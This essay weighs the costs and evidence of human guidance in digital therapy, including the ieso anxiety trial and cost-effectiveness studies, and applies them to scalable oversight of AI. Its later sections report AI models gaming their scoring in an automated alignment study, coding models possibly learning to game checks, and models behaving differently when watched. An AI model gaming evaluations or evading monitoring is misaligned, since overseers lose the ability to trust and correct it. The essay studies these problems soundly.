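The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that makes medical claims, such as treating insomnia. The American Psychological Association (2025) told Congress in testimony that patients need a prescription or order from a licensed provider to use these products. This involves a clinician at the start of treatment, but it doesn't mean anyone reads the conversations. Wellness chatbots that make no medical claims fall outside this system, even if people use them for depression.

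The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), which is not legally binding, recommends using chatbots only alongside care from a qualified professional. It also calls on developers to detect and interrupt harmful conversations and to involve psychologists throughout development.

In its testimony, the association asked Congress to ensure that "a human remains in the loop", meaning that people should oversee clinical decisions and help develop, deploy and evaluate AI. Engineers often use the phrase more strictly. Reviewing only some conversations could meet the association's standard, but neither document specifies how many conversations a clinician should read or how quickly someone should respond to an alert.

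## What human time costs and what it buys

A digital service's spending on guidance rises with the number of users, because each new person needs some of a coach's time. The cost of oversight depends mostly on the number of conversations, because someone who writes every day gives reviewers more to read than someone who writes once a month. Clinical design and testing cost about the same for 1,000 users as for 100,000, although the service has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the language model.

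Keeping one clinician available for crises at all hours takes 8,760 hours of cover a year, even if no alert arrives. The service needs a second clinician only when there are too many alerts for one to handle.

The table uses invented figures to compare a small and a large service. Staff cost $60 an hour, and each user gets 1.6 hours of guidance and has ten conversations a year. Reviewers read 5% of the conversations and spend five minutes on each.

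| Yearly cost | 1,000 users | 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | $96,000 | $9,600,000 |
| Reading conversations | $2,500 | $250,000 |
| One clinician always on call | $526,000 | $526,000 |
| Clinical design and testing | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total per user | $1,124 | $109 |

Guidance is 9% of the small service's costs and 88% of the large one's. A large company therefore has a strong financial reason to drop its guides, while a small one may struggle to afford a safety team. Reading every conversation would raise the cost of review from $2.50 to $50 per user, which is only about half the cost of guidance.

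Studies of routine care use similar cost categories. *Costs and Outcomes of a Therapist-Guided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* estimates costs per patient at four Norwegian hospitals from their spending on infrastructure and guidance. *Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, a Spanish study, predicts that costs will fall as a service grows and each professional covers more patients. Infrastructure costs per patient do fall with growth, but guidance costs per patient fall only if the professionals had spare time or start spending less time on each patient.

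Most of the possible saving comes from replacing face-to-face therapy sessions with guided online treatment. In *Effect of Internet-Based vs Face-to-Face Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a trial for obsessive-compulsive disorder, therapists spent 120 minutes a week on each face-to-face patient and 11 minutes on each guided online patient. Treatment cost $6,795 per person face to face, $603 online with a guide and $249 online without one, so moving treatment online saved about $6,200 and removing the guide saved another $354. With wider costs to society included, the guided version cost about $390 less than the unguided one, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference.

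### The ieso study

ieso Digital Health is a British company that provides therapy by typed conversation for the National Health Service (NHS). Palmer, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health*, tested its program for generalised anxiety with 299 adults. The program has six modules, which participants had nine weeks to complete. Its chatbot interprets what users type and mostly chooses replies that clinicians wrote in advance, with a small amount of generated text.

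A clinician assessed every participant before they started. Research coordinators phoned participants every two weeks, sent reminders to those who fell behind, and reported signs of risk to a clinician. Participants could ask for an appointment with a clinician at any point, and the study offered everyone another appointment at the end.

Palmer and colleagues compared the participants with past NHS patients who had waited for treatment, seen a therapist face to face, or exchanged typed messages with one. The table gives the average fall on the GAD-7 anxiety scale, from a starting score of about 12.5. The last column covers only people who had what the researchers considered a meaningful amount of treatment.

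| Group | Everyone who started (95% interval) | People with enough treatment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ieso program | 5.4 (4.8 to 6.0) | 7.4 (6.7 to 8.1) |
| Waiting | 1.9 (1.3 to 2.5) | 1.9 (1.3 to 2.5) |
| Face-to-face therapy | 6.0 (5.5 to 6.6) | 6.4 (5.8 to 7.0) |
| Typed therapy | 6.6 (6.1 to 7.1) | 7.5 (7.0 to 8.0) |

Participants improved much more than people who were waiting, and the gains lasted for at least a month after the program. The researchers had decided in advance to count the program as no worse than a therapist if it fell short by less than 1.8 points. Among everyone who started, it met that standard against face-to-face therapy but not against typed therapy, which was better by 1.2 points (0.4 to 2.0), because the interval extends past 1.8. The interval is also entirely above zero, so typed therapy did significantly better, although Palmer and colleagues write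 that the result approached significance for non-inferiority.

Clinicians spent an average of 97 minutes with each participant, including about 66 on the opening assessment and 25 on the final appointment. Appointments during the program averaged only five minutes per person, because just 46 people had one. The 97 minutes are therefore a poor measure of guidance. They also leave out the coordinators' calls, through which participants got much of their guidance, and any time clinicians spent on messages or notes. Four 15-minute calls, for example, would add an hour.

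The claim of "up to 8 times" less clinician time compares the 1.6 hours with a global average of about 15 therapy appointments. The saving is roughly fourfold compared with typical NHS treatment of about eight appointments. If those eight appointments do not include an assessment, the comparison understates the clinician time saved during treatment. Counting the coordinators' calls would reduce the saving in total staff time.

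### What matching can and cannot do

Palmer and colleagues used propensity matching to find comparable patients. They combined starting anxiety, starting depression, age, and whether the person had a chronic physical illness into one score. For each participant, they then looked for a past patient with a similar score. A 40-year-old with moderate anxiety and no chronic illness would usually be matched with someone similar.

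Matching cannot balance characteristics left out of the score. Many participants had answered an advertisement for a digital program, so they may have been keener on one than the average NHS patient. They could also earn up to £60 in vouchers for completing modules and assessments. Their problems interfered more with work and social life at the start, scoring 14.9 on a 40-point scale, compared with 10.6 for the waiting patients and 10.8 for the typed-therapy patients.

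The comparison of people who had enough treatment also leaves out 43% of the program's participants but only 15% of the matched face-to-face patients, because the standard for enough treatment differed between the two groups. If people who were not improving tended to stop early, this difference makes the program look better. Palmer and colleagues point out that the therapy groups could include people who recovered after a few sessions, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. The results for everyone who started avoid these exclusions and are less favourable to the program.

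Eighteen of the 20 authors work for ieso or a subsidiary, and the company funded the study. The 2026 *Correction* by Palmer, Marshall and colleagues only adds a master's degree to one author's name. The study is reasonable evidence that this package of software and people works much better than waiting. But everyone had human support, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the people.

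### The cost of one extra responder

A service can estimate what it pays for each additional person who responds to treatment:

cost per extra responder = hours per person × hourly cost ÷ difference in response rate

Suppose guidance takes 1.6 hours per person at $60 an hour, which comes to $96 per person. In the depression trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, overall response rates were 11 percentage points higher with a guide, and 7 points higher among people with moderate depression.

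$96 ÷ 0.11 ≈ $870

$96 ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1,370

These figures only illustrate the method. The hours come from a study of anxiety and include the assessment, the gains come from trials of depression, and the hourly cost is an assumption.

The cost per extra responder also depends heavily on how much guidance helps. The more cautious estimate, that about 18 people must be guided for each extra responder, raises the cost to about $1,700, and uncertainty in that estimate puts the range at about $1,000 to $7,000. Because the benefit of guidance fades within about six months, some of that money may pay for earlier recoveries rather than additional ones.

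A service that measures success by completed courses can pay for human support that does not help. At $60 an hour, the psychologists in the Amsterdam student trial by Koelen and colleagues would have cost about $900 for each additional student who finished, with no measurable improvement in symptoms.

### Economic evaluations

Health economists usually measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, so a year at a quality of life of 0.7 counts as 0.7 QALYs. This lets a health service compare therapy with surgery or medicine, but the questionnaires used to measure quality of life are often too general to detect a modest change in mood.

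Romero-Sanchiz, Nogueira-Arjona and colleagues (2017), in *Economic evaluation of a guided and unguided internet-based CBT intervention*, randomised 296 Spanish adults with mild or moderate depression to an online CBT course with a therapist, the same course without one, or improved care from their family doctor. The table gives the results after a year, with missing data estimated.

| | Doctor's care | Self-guided | Guided |
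|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost per person | €1,716 | €1,307 | €1,757 |
| Lost productivity, included in the total | €246 | €127 | €594 |
| Depression score (0 to 63, higher is worse) | 15.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Quality of life (1 is full health) | 0.706 | 0.785 | 0.788 |

Romero-Sanchiz and colleagues found that the self-guided course was as effective as the guided one and cost €450 less per person. The difference comes almost entirely from lost productivity, which varied so much between people that chance could easily explain it. It also leaves out the cost of the program and its therapists, so the resulting estimate for guidance of about €145,000 per QALY, far above the Spanish threshold of €21,000 to €25,000, can't be taken at face value.

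The trial also barely tested guidance, because only 13 of the 96 people in the guided group emailed a therapist. Its results give a health service good reason to offer the course, but little information about whether to pay for active guides.

Other direct comparisons also give little economic support for guidance. *Embrace Pain* (van de Graaf, Lodder and colleagues, 2026) reports that Paganini and colleagues found no economic advantage for guidance in a chronic pain program. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services*, a systematic review, describes a trial by Gilbody and colleagues in which guided patients were less depressed than unguided ones after four months but not after twelve, a benefit too brief to add many QALYs.

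Rohrbach, Dingemans and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness of Internet Interventions Compared With Treatment as Usual*, pooled 37 trials with 14,946 people. Most compared an online or telephone treatment with usual care or a waiting list. They valued a QALY at $40,000 and calculated the net benefit of treatment:

net benefit = $40,000 × extra QALYs − extra cost

Treatment added only 0.004 quality-adjusted life years per person, about a day and a half in full health, and cost about the same as the alternative. The pooled net benefit was $255 per person ($91 to $419). In the eight trials at low risk of bias, it was similar, at $244, but not statistically significant.

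Rohrbach and colleagues found that guided programs were cost-effective compared with usual care and self-guided ones were not. *Systematic review of economic evaluations for internet- and mobile-based interventions* also concludes that guided programs are likely to be cost-effective for depression and anxiety, and calls for more research on unguided ones. Neither finding shows that adding a guide is worth the money, because the guided and self-guided programs were mostly tested in different trials. At least four of the ten self-guided programs in Rohrbach and colleagues' analysis were for alcohol or drug use, where online treatment did poorly. The most precise estimate in the analysis was a net benefit of $356 for a self-guided Canadian program, although that trial was at high risk of bias.

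### Reaching more people with less help

A service with a fixed number of staff has to consider the people it turns away, as well as whether a guide's time is well spent on each person it treats. Linardon and colleagues argue that unguided programs could have a worthwhile effect on public health, despite being slightly less effective than guided ones, because they need far fewer resources.

Suppose a service has 1,600 staff hours a year and 5,000 people who want help. Suppose also that 25% of people respond without treatment and 50% respond to full therapy. The other response rates are the pooled ones for depression, including the 48% that probably overstates the benefit of guidance. The last column counts responders beyond the 25% expected without treatment.

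| Help per person | People treated | Response rate | Extra responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of therapy | 200 | 50% | 50 |
| Guided program, 1.6 hours | 1,000 | 48% | 230 |
| 20-minute screening call, then self-guided program | 4,800 | 37% | 576 |

The self-guided program produces the most responders even though it helps each person least, because the same staff can reach almost five times as many people as they could with guidance. This advantage depends on unmet demand. If only 1,000 people wanted help, the service could guide all of them and would gain nothing by offering less guidance.

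The self-guided option's lead also depends on people using the program, and it would disappear if the response rate fell below about 30%. That is plausible, because people complete much less of a course in ordinary use than in trials. A service could check by following up a random sample of its users, including those who stopped logging in.

### The objection from severity

Counting responders gives the same weight to a mildly depressed person whose score falls from 10 to 5 as to a severely depressed person whose score falls from 24 to 12. It can also make treating the most severely ill look like a poor use of staff time. Suppose one man needs 16 hours of therapy. Staff could use the same hours to make 48 screening calls, which in the example above lead to about six extra responders. By that count, the service should never treat him, even if he is in far more danger than any of the 48 people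 called.

Studies of low-contact programs offer little evidence about people like him. The ieso study excluded anyone with a PHQ-9 score of 16 or more or a significant risk of harm. It did include 87 people with severe anxiety, whose GAD-7 scores fell by an average of 7.9 points, more than in the milder groups. That is encouraging, but very high scores tend to fall more even without treatment, and the study did not break down its comparison with past patients by severity.

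A guide adds about twice as much to response rates in moderately severe depression as in moderate depression, so guiding the more severe group first serves two aims, increasing total benefit and prioritizing the people who are more unwell. If a service can guide only 200 people, choosing those with moderately severe depression would produce about 30 extra responders, compared with 14 if it chose those with moderate depression. The two aims conflict when people need much more than a guide. A service can protect those people by reserving therapy hours for them before allocating the rest, but it will reach fewer people overall.

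Another option is to start most people on the self-guided program and move those who do not improve to a guide or therapist. This saves staff time, but a person who needed therapy from the start may lose weeks. In the ieso study, clinicians' time ranged from 31 to 200 minutes per person, so a service that allots 1.6 hours to everyone will give some people too much time and others too little.

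## What this evidence implies for supervising AI at scale

A mental health company that cannot read every conversation faces a small version of a problem that AI researchers call scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Amodei and colleagues (2016), who described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI, and Bowman and colleagues (2022), who described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills needed for a task.

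People supervising AI may lack the time to read its output or the ability to judge it. A lack of time is easier to manage. Evidence from mental health bears mainly on the lack of time, because a psychologist can recognise one-sided advice to a user about a friend with bipolar disorder but may not have time to read it.

Programmers have the same shortage, because AI now writes code faster than they can read it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's response, an AI reviewer that checks every proposed change to the company's code and comments on likely faults. By October 2025, it also reviewed more than 100,000 changes a day from outside users. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a correction.

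Programmers find many of the comments useful, but these figures don't measure how many faults the reviewer misses. OpenAI tested the reviewer on faults that people had already found, so the test could not count those that nobody had noticed. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### A tempting argument

Trials of digital therapy seem to offer better evidence, because they have compared treatments with more and less human involvement for years. Someone might argue as follows:

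1. People do better in digital treatment when a human is involved.
2. They do better because the human catches the program's errors.
3. Generative AI makes more of these errors than fixed lessons do.
4. AI tools therefore need at least as much human involvement as online courses.

If this were right, a regulator could require chatbot companies to provide at least as much support as was typical in the trials, such as ten minutes per user per week.

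### Whether people do better with a human involved

Human support makes online courses more effective, although the average benefit in depression is less than one PHQ-9 point and fades within about six months. Nobody knows whether it also helps with generative chatbots. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 randomised trials and found that chatbots reduced symptoms by 0.30 standard deviations on average. After adjustment for the type of chatbot and control group, the effect was 0.03 standard deviations smaller in trials with human assistance. But only 4 of the 19 comparisons included human assistance, and the true difference could be as large as 0.6 in either direction.

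The classification is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report that 18 of the 26 studies in their wider review included human support. At least six of those must be among the 14 pooled trials, but only four comparisons were classified as having human assistance. They defined assistance as introducing the chatbot or guiding its use, so a clinician who only read transcripts would not count.

The term "human oversight" can be just as vague. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, a review of chatbots for cancer patients, found some human oversight in 15 of 24 reports. This oversight ranged from approving content during development to referring patients to other services, so the review cautions against counting all 15 as clinically monitored systems.

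### Whether the human catches the program's errors

The argument is weakest here, because clinicians check the lessons of an online course before release, which leaves the guide few errors to catch. In *What therapists do during guidance in individually tailored internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy*, Aminoff, Bielinski and colleagues (2025) examined what guides do instead. They coded all 1,055 messages that six trainee psychologists sent to 62 people with depressive symptoms, and counted 5,858 behaviours. The five most common types made up 83%.

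| What the therapist did | Share of behaviours | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Explained practical details | 26% | Reminding someone that treatment ends in a week |
| Prompted the participant | 21% | Asking for the weekly questionnaire |
| Showed interest in the participant's life | 14% | Being pleased that someone had a good week |
| Gave advice or feedback | 14% | Suggesting an easier task to start with |
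| Praised work | 10% | Praising someone for noticing their feelings |

No category covered correcting the program, and the researchers looked for behaviours outside the existing categories but found none. Six categories covered the therapists' own mistakes, such as missing a scheduled message. These mistakes occurred only 28 times.

The coding could have missed a few corrections. A therapist's message about a faulty lesson might have been coded under practical details, or the therapist might have passed the complaint to the research team without writing to the participant. Still, catching errors was probably a very small part of the job. *Good job!* reports similar results from an online treatment for bulimia, in which 95.4% of therapists' messages contained a supportive comment and 14.7% contained a comment that used CBT.

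Leung and colleagues found that clinicians were only slightly better guides than laypeople. If guides helped mainly by catching clinical errors, clinicians should have been much better. The trials were small, but the results fit better with the idea that guides help by encouraging people and giving feedback.

Trials of guided courses therefore provide very little evidence about the value of oversight. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice worsens one user in 1,000 by ten points on the PHQ-9. A reviewer who prevented all of that harm would improve the average score by 0.01 points, which no trial could detect. A coach who never saw the advice could improve the average by 0.8 points without preventing any of the harm.

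### Whether generative AI makes more errors

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of generative chatbots, whose designers cannot anticipate everything the language model will write. In one study, a chatbot responded to simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. In another, a chatbot cited articles that did not exist.

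Scripted programs make other errors, though. In the Woebot trial, the scripted version summarised users' problems less accurately than the generative one. Generative AI may misunderstand people less often but have more ways to tell them something dangerous. Better models could reduce both kinds of error.

How a service finds and fixes errors matters more than how many it makes. A bad sentence in a scripted lesson reaches every user, but once someone reports it, the service can correct it for everyone. A generative chatbot may never write the same bad sentence twice, so correcting one reply does not prevent the next bad one. This is a good reason to keep checking a chatbot after release, even if it makes fewer errors overall than a script.

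Current studies cannot show how much human checking automated psychological support needs. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that most of the 21 studies they examined reported no human monitoring during treatment, and only two described a formal process for recording adverse events. We know about Therabot's 13 corrections because clinicians read every reply. If nobody had read the replies, the trial might have reported no corrections and looked safer.

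### Whether AI tools need at least as much human involvement

The conclusion wrongly treats an hour of encouragement as interchangeable with an hour of checking. It also assumes that a person who checks an AI's work will find the errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Confirmation Bias*. They had 106 freelancers judge an AI's answers to 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and an invented language. All of them could research the answers online, and half also received the AI's suggestions for how to check its claims.

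The suggestions gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, the AI alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could question it before answering were right 69% of the time.

These participants were not experts, and a psychologist is much better equipped to judge a conversation about anxiety. But the results show that adding a person does not always provide an effective check. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

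A stronger argument for oversight would rest on evidence that chatbots sometimes give harmful replies, that reviewers find many of them, and that corrections arrive in time to help, rather than on trials of online courses. Therabot's corrections and the faults that Grow Therapy's reviewers found support the first two points, but no trial has tested whether review reduces harm. The evidence therefore does not establish whether AI tools need close human checking.

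### What may carry over to other AI systems

Matching human time to risk is probably the most useful idea. Guides help people with severe depression much more than people with mild symptoms, and Scult and colleagues direct reviewers to the conversations most likely to need them. Trębacz and colleagues use a similar principle to decide when the AI reviewer should comment on code. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, then:

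value of a comment = p × harm avoided − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a warning counts as 1 unit of harm and a false alarm adds 5. A comment about a minor bug that would do 10 units of harm is worthwhile only if it has more than a 40% chance of being correct. An alert about a suicidal crisis that would do 1,000 units of harm is worthwhile at anything above 0.6%. Programmers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, so OpenAI accepts that its code reviewer will miss some faults. A crisis detector should be set to allow many more false alarms, as long as clinicians have time to deal with them.

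People can also do some of the work before the AI starts. An opening interview can identify people who need a different treatment, though it does not replace guidance. Clinic staff had already judged that patients did not need emergency care before those patients talked to AMIE. In other settings, a manager could decide which tasks an AI system may do alone and which need approval. These early decisions make later checking easier, but checking is still needed because people and tasks can turn out differently from how they first appeared.

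Services should also measure outcomes separately from the system's own scores. At Grow Therapy, a language model judged that clients showed more motivation or readiness to act by the end of 64.9% of conversations. The company uses automated scores to help choose between versions of its coach, so it could choose one that produces more hopeful language but is no better at relieving depression. Collecting PHQ-9 scores from every user, including those who stopped using the coach, would help reveal this.

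Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows how a score can mislead. Nine copies of the company's AI model Claude looked for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. Their score was how much of the performance gap between the two models a method closed. Human researchers had reached 23%, and the copies reached 97%. But their best method produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some copies also tried to game the scoring, and the researchers had to find and disqualify those results.

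Finally, researchers can test an oversight arrangement in a randomised trial, as Recchia and colleagues did. With 106 participants, their study had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about four correct answers out of 48. Such tests are needed because help for reviewers sometimes works. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people checking debt-collection court filings with an AI assistant made 62% fewer errors on one requirement and about half as many on two others. They also worked 24% to 34% faster. The filings were not AI output, so the result may not apply to checking a chatbot.

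*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures of success. A mental health service could address both weaknesses by randomising real conversations to different kinds of review and following what happens to the users.

### Where the analogy fails

Therapy researchers can measure whether a chatbot helps depressed people without understanding how it works, by using a symptom questionnaire such as the PHQ-9. Many other AI projects lack such an outside measure of success. Experts may disagree for years about the quality of a research plan written by an AI system, for example. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that methods that check an AI's work step by step do well in mathematics, where a checker can verify each step, but that open-ended work often has no clear right answer to check against. Even in therapy,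 symptom scales measure benefit better than safety, and Olisaeloka and colleagues call for new measures of failures specific to generative AI.

A bad reply from a therapy chatbot usually harms one person at a time. The harm can be fatal, but the service has a chance to correct the system before it harms someone else. An AI agent, which can act as well as write, could delete a company's records and affect thousands of people at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents as they work, because an agent's errors can be irreversible and reviewing its output does not reliably catch them. Reading a sample of conversations the next day may be a reasonable way to improve a coach's empathy, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that controls payments. Chatbots can also harm many people at once, since an update that makes a model more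 agreeable affects every conversation.

Clinicians can also still judge most of what a therapy chatbot writes, but reviewers may not be able to do the same for an AI system that is better than they are at the task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that tested oversight methods in four games, including one in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

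The greatest difference is that an AI model may behave differently when people are watching, whereas a fixed lesson reads the same whether or not a psychologist is checking it. Trębacz and colleagues look for signs that OpenAI's coding model is learning to game its checks, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this directly. Researchers in the field of AI control design safeguards meant to work even if a model deliberately tries to defeat them.

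This possibility also makes random sampling less reliable. If reviewers find no harmful replies in a random sample, they can put an upper limit on the true rate only if the model behaves the same way in the conversations they don't read. Trials of online courses never had to test that assumption.
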